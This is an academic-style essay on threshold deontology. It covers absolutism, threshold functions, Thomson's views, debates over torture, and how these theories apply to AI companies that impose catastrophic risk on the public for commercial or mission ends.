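# Threshold deontology and endangering the public for commercial or mission ends

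## What is threshold deontology, and what would it have to license?

Threshold deontology is the view in moral philosophy that some acts, such as killing or torturing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, but become permissible when the harm they would prevent is great enough. The amount of prevented harm at which such an act becomes permissible is the threshold. Philosophers also call the view moderate deontology, because it lies between the view that these acts are never permissible and the view that they are permissible whenever they would do more good than harm.

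Consequentialism is the view that only the goodness of outcomes determines which acts are right. Consequentialists disagree about what makes an outcome good. Utilitarians count welfare, others also care how evenly people share it, and some treat violations of rights as bad outcomes and want as few of them as possible, whoever commits them. Deontology is the family of views on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. A constraint is a moral prohibition on such an act. It governs each person's own conduct, not the total number of violations, so a constraint against murder forbids committing one murder to stop five others. Thomas Nagel, writing about the conduct of the Vietnam War, gave the strictest version of the rule in *War and Massacre* (1972), that we "avoid murder at all costs, not that we prevent it at all costs". A person who breaks a constraint also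 wrongs somebody in particular, who then has standing to complain.

Two imaginary cases show why so many people find constraints plausible. In Trolley, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone turns it onto a siding, where it will kill one. In Transplant, five people in a hospital will die unless each receives a new organ, and their surgeon could save them all by killing a healthy patient and taking his organs. Each killing would save five people, so a consequentialist who sets aside any further effects must approve of both. Most people approve only of turning the trolley. Larry Alexander and Michael Moore's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that people universally condemn the surgeon.

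Deontologists disagree about what separates the two cases. Some point out that the surgeon uses the healthy patient's body as a means, whereas the five workers would survive even if the siding were empty. Others focus on the person acting, and say either that the surgeon intends harm while the bystander only foresees it, or that the surgeon creates a new danger while the bystander redirects an existing one. The choice among these explanations matters for risk, because if constraints forbid only intended harm, a person who knowingly endangers others without meaning to hurt them may be free to justify the risk by its good consequences.

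### The problem of catastrophe

Alexander and Moore raise the stakes beyond five lives against one. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example, a hidden nuclear device will kill ten, a thousand, or a million people unless A tortures an innocent person, B. Many would consider deontology refuted if it forbade the torture even when a million people would die.

*How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* (Johnson 2019) compares a catastrophe with the surgeon's case. Janik discovers a series of nuclear devices that will kill everyone from Washington to Boston. He can deactivate them only by reaching a detonator that someone has placed inside an innocent bystander, who will die if he removes it. On the West Coast, a surgeon named Leona faces the choice in Transplant. Anyone who thinks that Janik may kill but Leona may not must reject both case-by-case consequentialism,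 which favours both killings, and a strict prohibition, which rules them both out.

Absolutism is the view that some constraints may never be infringed, whatever the consequences. An absolutist tells Janik to leave the bystander alone. This answer is sometimes named after Kant, who endorsed the old saying that justice should be done though the world perish. The view is less callous than it sounds because, as Nagel explains, an absolutist can try to do as much good as possible by every permissible means. It also need not rest on a wish to keep one's own hands clean, since murder dirties them only if murder is already wrong. Nagel suggests instead that someone who does something horrible to another person owes a justification to the victim, not merely to the world at large. A rescuer can tell a man he leaves on a sinking ship that he had to save the others, but a torturer has nothing comparable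 to tell a prisoner whose fingernails he is pulling out. Nagel admits that a utilitarian would think a reasonable prisoner ought to see the justification, and that the suggestion needs much more development.

He also worried, more practically, that once officials begin to calculate whether an atrocity is worth it, "the usual speculations about the future of freedom, peace, and economic prosperity" would ease their consciences. This argument is about how people reason under temptation, and it could be sound even if Janik ought to kill the bystander. So even someone who rejects absolutism as a theory has a reason to want institutions to act, nearly always, as though it were true.

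Few philosophers defend absolutism as a theory without reservation. Nagel offered only a "somewhat qualified" defence, and allowed that an absolutist position may become impossible to maintain when the opposing considerations are "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". In *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, McMahan (2008) opposes torture but still holds that the case against it cannot plausibly be absolutist.

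Threshold deontologists keep the constraint but hold that it gives way when enough is at stake. In the encyclopedia's illustration, A may not torture B to save two people but may do so to save a thousand, provided the threshold lies between those numbers. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, argues that the threshold has to be high for the view to count as deontology at all, and that in practice its holders will therefore side with absolutists far more often than against them. He quotes a sentence in which Nagel gives fifty deaths as an example of the evil needed to justify killing one innocent person, though he warns against reading Nagel as a clear supporter of the view. These figures are only illustrations, and they vary widely, from fifty to a thousand to the population of the eastern seaboard. Threshold deontologists also disagree about whether every constraint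 has the same threshold or whether the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong.

Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguishes infringing a right from violating it, and Johnson extends the distinction to constraints. To infringe a constraint is to act against it, and to violate it is to infringe it impermissibly. For an absolutist, every infringement is a violation. For a threshold deontologist, Janik infringes the constraint against killing but does not violate it, while Leona would do both if she took the organs. The distinction leaves open that Janik's bystander is still owed something, because the constraint continues to apply to him even though Janik may act against it.

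Alexander and Moore list four further replies to the problem of catastrophe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and they regard all four as evasions:

- Elizabeth Anscombe held that a truly moral person would not even consider breaking a moral norm to avert disaster. Alexander and Moore take this to be absolutism with an impatient tone.
- Bernard Williams thought that such situations lie beyond morality, and even beyond reason, so that people simply act. Yet he expected them to do what they have to do, torture included, which suggests that he thought there was a right answer after all.
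- One can condemn the torture as wrong and praise the torturer for doing it. This is of little use to someone who has not yet decided what to do.
- One can say that moral reasons forbid the torture and that all-things-considered reasons, the ones that finally govern a decision, support it. It then becomes hard to see why anyone should care what the moral reasons forbid.

Nagel's essay ends with a view close to these replies, though not the same as any of them. He thought that a person might face a choice in which every course is wrong. That person may have to do something terrible, but "It does not become all right." A threshold deontologist disagrees on this point, because past the threshold the act is permissible. A person who accepts Nagel's account might act as Janik does, but could not claim to have been entitled to.

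### Where the view comes from

The idea is older than its name. Two years after Nagel's essay, Robert Nozick defended strong individual rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), but in a footnote he raised the possibility of breaking constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". The encyclopedia credits him with the phrase "moral catastrophes" for such cases.

The term "threshold deontology" came out of a dispute about real interrogations. In the late 1980s the Landau Commission reported on the methods that Israel's General Security Service had used on terrorist suspects, and concluded that they were "largely to be defended, both morally and legally". Michael Moore, a philosopher of criminal law, examined that conclusion in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), where he called himself a "threshold deontologist". He later republished the article in a book, and in a passage that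 Cook quotes from it, Moore says that in almost all the real decisions an interrogator will face, and perhaps all of them, the consequences are not horrendous enough to justify torturing an innocent person, and below that threshold his ban works just as an absolutist's would.

Larry Alexander answered Moore in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), and the objection that still heads the list is that there seems to be no reason to set the threshold at a thousand lives rather than nine hundred or two thousand. Alexander and Moore later wrote the encyclopedia entry together, which may be why it presents threshold deontology as one of only two plausible answers to catastrophe and then discusses its problems at some length.

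### The question for a company

Companies that build advanced AI say that their products could cause a catastrophe, and they build them anyway. Some of the reasons they give are commercial, such as the need for revenue and investment. Others concern a mission, either the good they expect the technology to do or the worse outcome they hope to prevent by building it themselves. If they are right about the danger, they are exposing members of the public to a risk of death, and most of those people have never been asked. The classic cases only partly resemble this situation. Whether a threshold deontologist could accept either kind of reason as a justification depends on four narrower questions.

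One question is whether imposing a risk, meaning raising other people's chance of being harmed whether or not harm follows, breaches a constraint at all. Janik's bystander will certainly die, whereas a company that releases a dangerous system may in the end hurt nobody. If constraints cover only harm itself, or only intended harm, the company may not have breached any by taking the risk, and it needs no threshold to excuse it. But a constraint against every risk would forbid driving to lunch, which slightly endangers everyone on the road. A workable constraint has to prohibit imposing some risks but not others.

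The threshold is also harder to reach than Janik's case suggests. Janik infringes the constraint by killing one person to save millions, whereas the company endangers millions. Whatever would justify that risk has to be weighed against a possible loss about as large as the disasters that philosophers usually imagine averting by infringing a constraint, though the loss must be discounted in some way for the chance that it never happens.

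The company must also show that its reasons are of a kind that can count. In Alexander's summary of Moore's position, a large enough surplus of good can make the forbidden act permissible, "especially" when the act averts something horrible rather than merely making people quite well off. Investor stakes, meaning what shareholders and lenders would lose or fail to gain if the company did not impose the risk, seem at first sight to fit that description poorly. Mission stakes, meaning the benefits a company says its work will bring to the world or the dangers it says its work will avert, are more mixed. Preventing a disaster is the sort of thing Moore had in mind, but making a prosperous society richer is not, or not obviously.

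The last problem is who judges whether the threshold has been met. A philosopher who invents a case can stipulate that the bomb is real, the detonator will work, and there is no other way. A company can only estimate how dangerous its product is and what would happen if it held back, and it stands to gain if the estimates favour going ahead. Believing the estimates sincerely does not solve this problem. In a note on the legal defence of necessity, Moore says that terrorists may sincerely believe their killings do more good in the long run. He writes that the defence does not protect them, just as it would not protect an interrogator who believed the same about torturing an innocent child.

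## How does a threshold work?

Michael Moore compares threshold deontology to a dam, an analogy that Cook reports and Moore credits to the philosopher Joseph Raz. The water behind the dam is the harm that will happen if everyone keeps to the constraint, and the height of the dam is the threshold. However fast the water rises, it changes nothing downstream until it passes the top and spills over. So if killing one innocent person becomes permissible when it would save a thousand lives, killing him to save 999 is still forbidden, just as it is to save two.

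Cook points out a difference between the two. Engineers choose the height of a dam largely from facts about the water it has to hold, whereas a threshold deontologist has to begin with the constraint and ask how serious it is to break it. Only then can she say what consequences would be bad enough. (Writers also differ over whether an act becomes permissible at the threshold or only just beyond it, but nothing of substance turns on this.)

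### One threshold or many

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alexander and Moore call a threshold fixed if it is the same for every constraint, so that if it takes a thousand lives to justify killing a man, it also takes a thousand to justify lying to him. They call a threshold sliding if it rises with the seriousness of the wrong. In their example, it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby.

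A fixed threshold is hard to place well. If it is set at a thousand lives, nobody may lie to save three people from a gunman, but if it is set at three, the surgeon in Transplant may take the organs. Cook expects most threshold deontologists to prefer a sliding threshold for this reason, and thinks that view fits common sense. Brennan (1995), in *Thresholds for Rights*, takes the same view of rights and holds that much less has to be at stake to justify punching someone on the nose than to justify killing him.

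A sliding threshold needs a measure of stringency, meaning how strongly a constraint binds. If stringency is measured only by what it takes to override the constraint, then saying that more stringent constraints have higher thresholds is true but explains nothing. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) avoids this circularity by proposing that a claim, a right that one person holds against another, is more stringent the worse its infringement would be for the person who holds it. Kicking A in the shin would bruise him, so a stranger may do it to save four lives. The surgeon in Transplant would also save a net four lives, but his victim would die, and saving four lives is not enough to justify that.

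On Thomson's account, how stringent a claim is depends on what the act does to the victim in the circumstances, however mild that kind of act usually is. If B has a strange disease that makes a kick in the shin fatal, his claim against being kicked is at least as stringent as his claim against being killed. In her other example, a battery is wired to a man's doorbell so that pressing it would kill Nicholas. Normally nobody has any right that a man not press his own doorbell, but here Nicholas has a very stringent claim that the man not press it.

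### Threshold functions

Zamir and Medina (2010), in *Law, Economics, and Morality*, propose building moral constraints into economic models. They would use mathematical threshold functions to determine whether an act or legal rule that infringes a constraint is permissible. A threshold function takes the harm an act would do and gives the amount of good that would justify the act.

The simplest functions count only deaths. Let *D* be the number of innocent people an act would kill, and *S* the number it would save. A consequentialist who counts only lives allows the act whenever *S* is at least as large as *D*. A threshold deontologist can ask for more in three ways:

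- An additive rule permits the act if *S* ≥ *D* + *K*, where *K* is a fixed number of extra lives.
- A multiplicative rule permits it if *S* ≥ *m* × *D*, where *m* is the number of people it must save for each person it kills, and is greater than one.
- A combined rule permits it if *S* ≥ *m* × *D* + *K*.

Under a sliding threshold, *K* and *m* are larger for more stringent constraints, so a rule against breaking legs would have smaller values than a rule against killing.

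Suppose a train full of poison gas is heading for a town, and the only way to stop it is to blow up a bridge with ten people on it. Let *K* be 100 and *m* be 50, which is Nagel's illustrative figure for killing one person. Under the additive rule, blowing up the bridge must save at least 110 people. Under the multiplicative rule it must save 500, and under the combined rule 600. If the town has 300 inhabitants, only the additive rule permits the explosion. If the town has 550, the additive and multiplicative rules both permit the explosion, but the combined rule does not.

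With the same values of *K* and *m*, the number of people that an act must save changes with the number it kills as follows:

| People killed | Additive rule | Multiplicative rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 50 | 150 |
| 10 | 110 | 500 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 50,000 | 50,100 |

The additive rule requires an act to save a fixed number of lives more than it takes, so each further victim raises the requirement by only one. It is the stricter of the two simple rules when an act kills one or two people, but it allows killing a thousand people to save 1,100, which most deontologists would find appalling. The multiplicative rule fits better with the idea that each victim has his own complaint, because every additional victim raises the requirement by fifty. The combined rule adds a further requirement for killing anyone at all.

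### Does the ratio stay the same?

Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, doubts that functions are the right way to think about the limits of constraints. He argues that moral judgments are discontinuous and that following a rule should not feel like working out a sum. He also argues that no linear function, whose graph is a straight line, will work. We might feel that killing ten innocent people is justified only if it saves ten thousand, a ratio of 1,000 to one. At that ratio, killing 10 million people would have to save 10 billion. We therefore could not use an atomic bomb that would kill 10 million innocent people and save the entire human race of 7 billion, which seems wrong.

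The example rules out the multiplicative rule, but not every linear rule. A combined rule with *m* at 500 and *K* at 5,000 requires exactly 10,000 lives for killing ten people and about 5 billion for killing 10 million, so it fits both of Wonnell's judgments. But a straight line can pass through any two points, and a third judgment may not fit. The same rule requires 5,500 lives for killing one person. Somebody who thinks that 1,000 would be enough for one, and 10,000 for ten, is back to the plain ratio of 1,000 to one and needs a nonlinear rule to allow the bomb.

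In the example, the bomb saves the entire human race, so the 10 million people it kills would presumably have died anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists hastening an imminent death among the acts that some deontologists place outside the constraint against killing. Some people may be willing to use the bomb mainly for this reason, rather than because of the ratio. A better test would be a bomb that kills 10 million people who were otherwise safe. The intuition in favor of using it is probably weaker in that case, though it may well survive.

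If so, the simplest repair is a curve on which the ratio of people saved (*S*) to people killed (*D*) falls as the numbers grow. One such rule permits the act if *S* ≥ *c* × *D*^*a*, where *c* is the number of people an act must save if it kills one, and *a*, between zero and one, controls how quickly the curve flattens. With *a* at 0.9 and *c* at about 1,259, killing ten people requires saving ten thousand, as Wonnell suggests, and killing 10 million requires saving about 2.5 billion, so a slight bend is enough. A much stronger bend gives absurd results. If *a* is 0.5 and killing ten still requires saving ten thousand, the rule allows someone to kill 10 million people to save 10 million, and beyond that to kill more people than she saves. A rule of this kind therefore needs a second condition that keeps *S* well above *D*.

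A falling ratio also gives the last of the 10 million victims less protection than he would have had as the only victim. That is hard to explain to him, which should trouble a deontologist who justifies constraints by what we owe each individual. She could instead keep the ratio at 1,000 to one for ordinary cases and add a separate rule for the survival of humanity. The requirement would then drop suddenly instead of gradually. This is closer to Wonnell's own diagnosis that the two cases seem "morally separate". But the deontologist would have to say which disasters fall under the separate rule and why that line is not arbitrary.

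### Whose gains count?

Thomson thinks it matters a great deal how benefits are spread across people, which the rules so far have ignored in adding up lives. Suppose kicking A would produce a large total benefit, but only because a huge number of people would each get a small satisfaction from it. She thinks nobody may kick A for that. To rule it out, she proposes a strong condition, that at least one person's gain must be enough on its own to justify infringing A's claim. She calls this the High-Threshold Thesis and sums it up by saying that "where claims are concerned, the numbers do not count".

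Suppose, using invented units, that a gain of 100 units would justify kicking A, and that the kick would give a million people a thousandth of a unit each. Their gains total 1,000 units, so a rule based only on totals permits the kick. Thomson's condition forbids it because each person's gain is 99.999 units short. If the kick would instead save one man from going blind, which we count as 500 units, both rules permit it. The choice between these rules also determines whether small gains to many investors could ever add up to a justification.

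Thomson finds it plain that nobody may kill one person to save one other, whatever horror the other faces. If numbers do not count, as the thesis holds, then nobody may kill one person to save a billion either. She calls the claim against being killed maximally stringent, meaning that no amount of good would justify infringing it, and she believes the same of claims against being blinded or losing one's legs. So the thesis makes her an absolutist about the gravest wrongs and a threshold deontologist about minor ones, such as a kick in the shin. Janik would have to spare the bystander with the detonator, at least if the bystander would otherwise have lived.

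Thomson knows that large numbers make people nervous about this. She suspects they are really thinking that the victim ought to volunteer when billions of lives depend on him. She replies that perhaps he ought to, but it does not follow that others may force him. Many people who ought to give blood do not, and nobody may take it from them against their will. The reply works well for blood, where one refusal does little harm because another donor will usually come forward. It is less convincing when a billion people would die because of the refusal, and someone who already thinks that Janik may kill will find little in it to change her mind.

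Her later arguments do not rest on the thesis, and she accepts that some readers will reject it. But she adds that those readers still need some limit on how benefits may be spread, since nobody may kill a person to spare billions of others a minor headache. An obvious compromise is to add up benefits only when each is serious enough compared with what the victim would lose. Averted deaths could then add up to justify a killing, and Janik may act, but no number of averted headaches could justify one. The compromise still needs an account of which losses are serious enough. A broken leg is much worse than a headache but much less bad than death, and it is unclear whether any number of broken legs should count.

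### Reaching the number is not enough

Thomson also doubts that any formula could tell us in general when it is permissible to infringe a claim, because too much depends on the situation. If there is another way to produce the same good without infringing anyone's claim, then the agent must take it, however weak the claim and however large the good. Asking for consent is one such way. If A would agree to be kicked, or would agree for a price, then the stranger should ask him first. (Paying for his consent changes who ends up with the benefit, as Thomson notes, but it does not make the benefit disappear.)

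A threshold function must count everyone an act would kill, including people it isn't aimed at. Suppose villains will kill five people unless someone kicks A, but A is standing next to B at the edge of a cliff, and the kick will knock B off. The kick would only bruise A, and it would save four lives on balance. It is still wrong, because it would kill B, and four lives are not enough to justify killing him.

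The threshold is the same whether people are endangered by nature or by other people. In a variant of Transplant, the Mafia threatens to murder five of the surgeon's patients unless he cuts up a healthy young man. Thomson thinks he must refuse, as he must when the five are dying of disease. The case for cutting up the young man rests on how good it would be for the five to live, which is the same in both cases. So it takes as many threatened deaths to reach the threshold when the threat is a crime as when it is an accident.

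### Above the threshold

Alexander and Moore write in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that once the consequences are dire enough, "consequentialism takes over". Taken literally, this means that the agent must infringe the constraint, because consequentialism requires, rather than merely permits, the best outcome. If the threshold were a thousand lives, a person who had to refuse to kill to save 999 would have to kill to save a thousand, and at no number would she be free to choose.

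A threshold deontologist need not accept this. Thomson's principles specify only when infringing a claim is permissible, and in Trolley she agrees that the bystander may turn the trolley but denies that he has to. She also argues that the people in danger have no claim to be saved. Suppose that Alfred, who needs a heart, did have such a claim against the surgeon. He would lose as much by dying as the healthy young man would, so by Thomson's measure their claims would be equally stringent, and the surgeon could toss a coin to decide whether to kill the young man or let Alfred die. Since the surgeon plainly may not do that, Alfred has no such claim. If Thomson is right, someone who refuses to infringe a constraint does not violate the rights of the people he could have saved.

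She might still act wrongly. Thomson says that it would be monstrous not to throw a life preserver to a drowning child when this is easy, whether or not the child has a claim to it. Alexander and Moore find it equally plausible that our freedom to do less than the best has a threshold too, so that we lose it when enough is at stake. There could then be two thresholds, a lower one at which killing becomes permissible and a higher one at which it becomes obligatory. Between them, a conscientious person may either kill or refrain. This gap seems attractive for killing, since many people who would permit Janik to kill the bystander would hesitate to condemn him if he could not bring himself to do it.

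Alexander and Moore leave open whether, above the threshold, we should count further lives as consequentialists do, keep giving extra weight to the harm we do ourselves, or reason in some other way. The choice of function settles much of this. In the train example, raising the number of victims from ten to eleven raises the additive requirement from 110 to 111, so above the threshold each further victim counts the same as one person saved. Under the multiplicative rule the requirement rises from 500 to 550, so a victim always counts for more than one person saved.

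But even the multiplicative rule has a loophole if we apply it only to totals. Suppose killing the ten people on the bridge would save 600. The rule requires only 500, so the extra 100 are enough to cover killing two more people. If those two deaths would save nobody, Thomson's condition about alternatives rules them out, because the agent could save the same 600 people without them. But suppose the two extra killings would save five more people. The total is then 605 saved for twelve killed, which still meets the fifty-to-one ratio, even though the last two victims were killed to save only five people. In a large enough emergency, the surplus from justified killings could permit many others that could not be justified separately. A threshold deontologist can prevent this by requiring each additional killing to save enough additional people, which in this example means fifty for each victim.

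Finally, even a justified infringement may leave the agent owing the victim something, apart from any remorse the agent ought to feel. Alexander and Moore describe two ways of understanding a duty that other considerations have overridden. The duty may have been only a rough guide to what one ought to do, in which case nothing remains of it, or it may have force of its own, and the agent may still have to apologise or pay compensation for not fulfilling it. The second understanding suits threshold deontologists better, because they say the constraint still applies above the threshold.

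Compensation can also affect what one may do in the first place. Thomson suggests that when an agent must infringe one of two claims, it might be right to infringe the more stringent one if the agent can make up for that harm later but could not make up for the other. An agent cannot compensate someone who has died, but may owe something to that person's family.

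## Is a constraint that can be overridden still a constraint?

Threshold deontologists say that the constraint against killing still applies to Janik's bystander even though Janik may kill him. Critics doubt that this means anything. If enough good can override any constraint, then whether an act is permissible seems to depend ultimately on its consequences, and the constraint was only ever a strong reason to be weighed against others. Some critics conclude that threshold deontology is a mixture of two theories, and others that it is consequentialism with unusual weights.

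### A mixture of two theories

Saul Smilansky argues in *Can Deontologists Be Moderate?* (2003) that threshold deontology is a mixed view. He imagines that terrorists will destroy a major city unless someone punishes an innocent person. He allows that punishing the person might be the right decision, but thinks nobody could make it as a deontologist, because a deontologist has to oppose such a "paradigm of injustice". On his view, anyone who honours a constraint only up to some point is a pluralist, who cares about both constraints and consequences and lets each prevail in different circumstances. He would keep the word "deontology" for absolutism.

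Threshold deontology mixes constraints with concern for outcomes, which creates a problem that a pure theory lacks, so the question is about more than a label. A constraint gives each of us a reason concerning our own conduct, whereas a good outcome gives everybody the same reason to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that we cannot just weigh one kind of reason against the other without losing what was distinctive about the first. Once Leona weighs her reason not to kill her healthy patient against five lives, or five thousand, it is hard to see how that reason differs from the badness of any other outcome.

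In *Deontologists Can Be Moderate*, Cook (2017) replies that Smilansky's phrase "half-and-half" misdescribes threshold deontology. Nagel's illustrative figure of fifty deaths would give the constraint against murder about fifty times the weight of competing consequences. Cook concedes that a theory with a ratio of 70:30, or even 80:20, might deserve to be called pluralism, so he insists on high thresholds. He adds that constraints guide nearly all of a threshold deontologist's everyday choices. She doesn't calculate the consequences before refusing to steal or kill, and she deliberates about them only when they are severe enough to come near the threshold.

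All this shows that a threshold deontologist will seldom act as a consequentialist would, but her constraints could still be just very large weights. Cook therefore proposes a structural difference. Someone who lets people die rather than infringe a constraint does nothing wrong in any respect, provided the deaths fall short of the threshold. Someone who infringes it above the threshold does something wrong in one respect, though her act is right overall. Cook considers the objection that this is lopsided, since infringing a constraint is partly wrong on both sides of the threshold, but letting people die is not even partly wrong below it. He answers that the theory is deontological at its core, so consequences have no normative significance until they pass the threshold.

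That will not persuade Smilansky, who disputes whether the theory is deontological at its core. It also fits badly with Cook's claim that, above the threshold, the good an act does outweighs its wrongness. If a thousand lives outweigh the wrong of a killing, 999 must nearly outweigh it, so they must have some significance. An idea of Joseph Raz's, which the encyclopedia describes in another context, might help. Raz thought that a norm can both give us a reason to obey it and disqualify some of the reasons for disobeying. A threshold could then be the point at which the disqualification ends. The 999 lives would weigh a great deal, but the agent would not yet be free to count them. The encyclopedia cautions that Raz's idea needs considerable elaboration and defence.

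### The same verdicts from a weighted consequentialism

Alexander and Moore also write in the encyclopedia that threshold deontology with a sliding threshold is "perhaps" extensionally equivalent to an agency-weighted form of consequentialism, meaning the two give the same verdict in every case. They cite a 1982 paper by Amartya Sen.

The multiplicative rule shows how this could work. Suppose an agent must do whatever leads to the least badness, and she counts each death she causes as 50 and each death she fails to prevent as 1. Killing one person to save *S* others then has a badness of 50, and refusing has a badness of *S*. She may kill when *S* is 50 or more, which matches the multiplicative rule with *m* set to 50. Lighter wrongs get smaller weights, so their thresholds are lower. The fixed number *K* in the combined rule can be counted as the badness of killing anyone at all.

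The match is not perfect, though, and improving it takes unusual assumptions. If every killing counted as 50 whoever committed it, then under the theory Janik should commit one murder to prevent two, which is what a constraint forbids. So each agent must give extra weight only to her own killings, which makes the same death worse from Janik's standpoint than from a passer-by's. Consequentialists, however, generally hold that the goodness of an outcome does not depend on who is judging it.

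The weights must also depend on time. Suppose a repentant poisoner's two victims will die unless she kills a third person and gives them his organs. If she refuses, she will have caused two deaths, with a badness of 100. If she kills him, she will have caused only one, so on the weighted theory she should kill him. A threshold deontologist would forbid it, because saving two people is not enough to justify killing a third, whoever poisoned them. To match that verdict, the theory must give extra weight only to killings that the agent would commit now. Some deontologists also want to let an agent refuse to kill above the threshold, and the theory needs some way to allow that.

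After all these repairs, the consequentialist copy shares the deontologist's special concern with what I myself am about to do. Some consequentialists welcome that result. Portmore, in *Consequentializing Constraints*, combines a consequentialism that ranks outcomes relative to the agent with a Kantian theory of value, and argues that it accommodates constraints better than the standard deontological account does. He thinks consequentialism's ability to reproduce constraints counts in its favour and does not count against common sense. A threshold deontologist can reply that theories with the same verdicts may still explain them differently. She thinks that killing the bystander wrongs him because of what it does to him, not because it makes the world worse from the killer's standpoint. Comparing the theories' verdicts about what to do cannot settle which explanation is right.

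### Do people become resources?

Alexander's objection is different and concerns the victim. In a passage that Johnson quotes, he says the theory treats people as "expendable resources once the threshold is reached". If the threshold is a thousand people, then once a thousandth person wanders into danger, anybody may use a bystander to rescue them, even though nothing about the bystander has changed.

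Cook answers that using the bystander this way remains intrinsically wrong, even when it is the right thing to do overall. Johnson gives a fuller answer by comparing two people who each save a net 10,000 lives. Claudia, a wealthy entrepreneur, can save 10,000 people by giving a charity a million dollars that she will hardly miss. Janik can save 10,001 by killing the bystander with the detonator inside him. Johnson supposes that morality requires both to act. If Claudia gives proudly and without hesitation, we admire her, but if Janik killed in the same spirit, we would worry about his character. We expect him to act with some reluctance, to mourn, and to try to memorialise the person he killed. Since the net number of lives saved is the same, Johnson looks for the difference in what Janik has to do to another person.

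Johnson then asks which emotion would be fitting for Janik. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and feels something heavier than an onlooker's regret, which Williams called agent-regret. Johnson finds this too weak for Janik, because he kills deliberately. Ordinary remorse doesn't fit either, because it would suggest that he should have done otherwise. She borrows the term "tragic-remorse" from Stephen de Wijze, who applied it to a prime minister who wholeheartedly opposes torture but resorts to it because of a ticking bomb. Tragic-remorse mixes guilt and shame with pride and anguish, and often comes with reparations. De Wijze thinks such a person does wrong in order to do right. Johnson denies that Janik does wrong, but she thinks that without tragic-remorse he would not fully respect the bystander, and others could fairly criticise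 him.

The contrast with Claudia convincingly describes how we judge people, but it is weaker as evidence that the constraint is still in force. A consequentialist can also want people to find killing hard, since those who find it easy are dangerous, and Johnson concedes that consequentialists might capture the same results. The killer's remorse may also be little comfort to the bystander.

A constraint that still applies ought to affect what Janik may do as well as how he should feel. Suppose he finds a second way to stop the bomb, which spares the bystander but lets two of the 10,001 die. A consequentialist who counts only lives tells him to kill the bystander, because one death is better than two. So does a threshold deontologist who thinks the constraint lapses once the stakes are high enough. But if the constraint is still in force, Janik must use the second method, because killing the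 bystander would now save only two more people, too few to justify the killing. The weighted consequentialist agrees, so the case does not distinguish her view from the deontologist's. Requiring the second method still answers Alexander better than remorse does, because it means the bystander is not simply available for use, even when thousands of people are in danger.

### Respect for the many

Johnson also tries to show that the threshold itself has a deontological source. She doubts that human dignity generates constraints and human welfare limits them, partly because dignity and welfare would then be considerations of the same kind, and overriding either should give a person reason to feel something like tragic-remorse. Someone who refused to murder one innocent to save two would then have to feel this about the two. Johnson thinks this person might feel sad about them but should not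 feel responsible.

Johnson's own proposal relies on dignity alone. The 10,001 people have dignity just as the bystander does, and she argues that respecting them requires acknowledgment, her term for giving them a place in our deliberations whenever our action or inaction will affect them. She thinks acknowledgment is sincere only if in some situation the person would be a "difference-maker", someone whose fate changes our conclusion about what to do. An absolutist may say that he has considered the 10,001, but once he sees that saving them would infringe a constraint, no number of them could change his conclusion. A large enough number could change a threshold deontologist's conclusion, though it would have to be far more than Leona's five patients, because doing harm is morally weightier than allowing it. Johnson does not claim that her argument determines the number.

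The absolutist can fairly reply that the 10,001 change many of his conclusions. For their sake he will search all night for another way to disarm the bomb, or spend his savings on evacuating them. Each of them therefore makes a difference in many situations, so he passes the test as Johnson words it. He fails only a narrower test, which requires that they be able to change his mind about killing the bystander. But the dispute is over whether anything should be able to change his mind about that.

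The narrower test also proves too much. Most people think that no number of headaches could justify killing someone, but that does not mean they fail to acknowledge people with headaches. We can take someone's interest seriously and still conclude that it could never justify a particular act. Johnson could answer that death is different, because each of the 10,001 stands to lose as much as the bystander does, and it is hard to see how a rule that sacrifices them all for him respects everyone equally. That is a serious argument against absolutism, but it depends on the size of the loss and would be just as strong without any claim about what sincere acknowledgment involves.

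Johnson also puts her point in terms from Frances Kamm and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. People are more inviolable when there are fewer circumstances in which others may harm them, and more unignorable when there are fewer in which others may allow them to be harmed. Threshold deontology gives up some inviolability in return for more unignorability. Johnson admits that we still need to work out how to weigh the two. McMahan has complained that opponents of torture rely on an unexplained notion of human dignity. Johnson and the absolutists both start from dignity but reach opposite conclusions, which lends his complaint some support.

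### Modern absolutism

Some recent writers reject every exception to the ban on torture. *Heaven*, an essay published by the UCLA Law Review, rejects exceptions even in theory, including for ticking bombs and kidnappers of children. It notes that many who condemn torture in the strongest terms still seem to leave some room for it.

According to a summary in Opinio Juris' *Is Torture Always Wrong?* (2011), one possibility the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron discusses, in considering what an absolute rule would have to be like, is that immoral methods taint whatever good they secure. The lives an interrogator saves by torture would then count for less towards a threshold. But the people he saves have done nothing wrong, and their lives are worth as much to them whatever method he used.

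Perhaps we instead treat moral rules like the rules of a game, which our goals give us no reason to break. A chess player who is desperate to win has no reason to move her bishop like a queen, because her wish to win gives her reasons only to choose among legal moves. This explains better than tainting does why numbers might never matter, since no prize is large enough to make the move legal. But a chess player can stop playing if the building catches fire, and an absolutist has to explain why nobody may set morality aside in a similar emergency.

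Mendus (2012) argues in *Professor Waldron Goes to Washington* that Waldron's arguments for absolutism either depend on religious conviction or support only rule utilitarianism, the view that we should follow whichever rules would do the most good if people generally accepted them. If she is right, his secular arguments go no further than Nagel's worry about officials who calculate.

Kramer (2014), in *Torture and Moral Integrity*, distinguishes two senses in which the prohibition on torture might be called absolute. A weakly absolute prohibition is binding in every possible situation. A strongly absolute one is also more important than any duty that could conflict with it, though the conflicting duties remain real. This gives the strict absolutist a further reply to Johnson. An official who refuses to torture, and so fails to save a city, has kept the more important duty but breached her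 duty to protect the city's people. She can acknowledge that they had a claim on her, and she owes a remedy for the breach.

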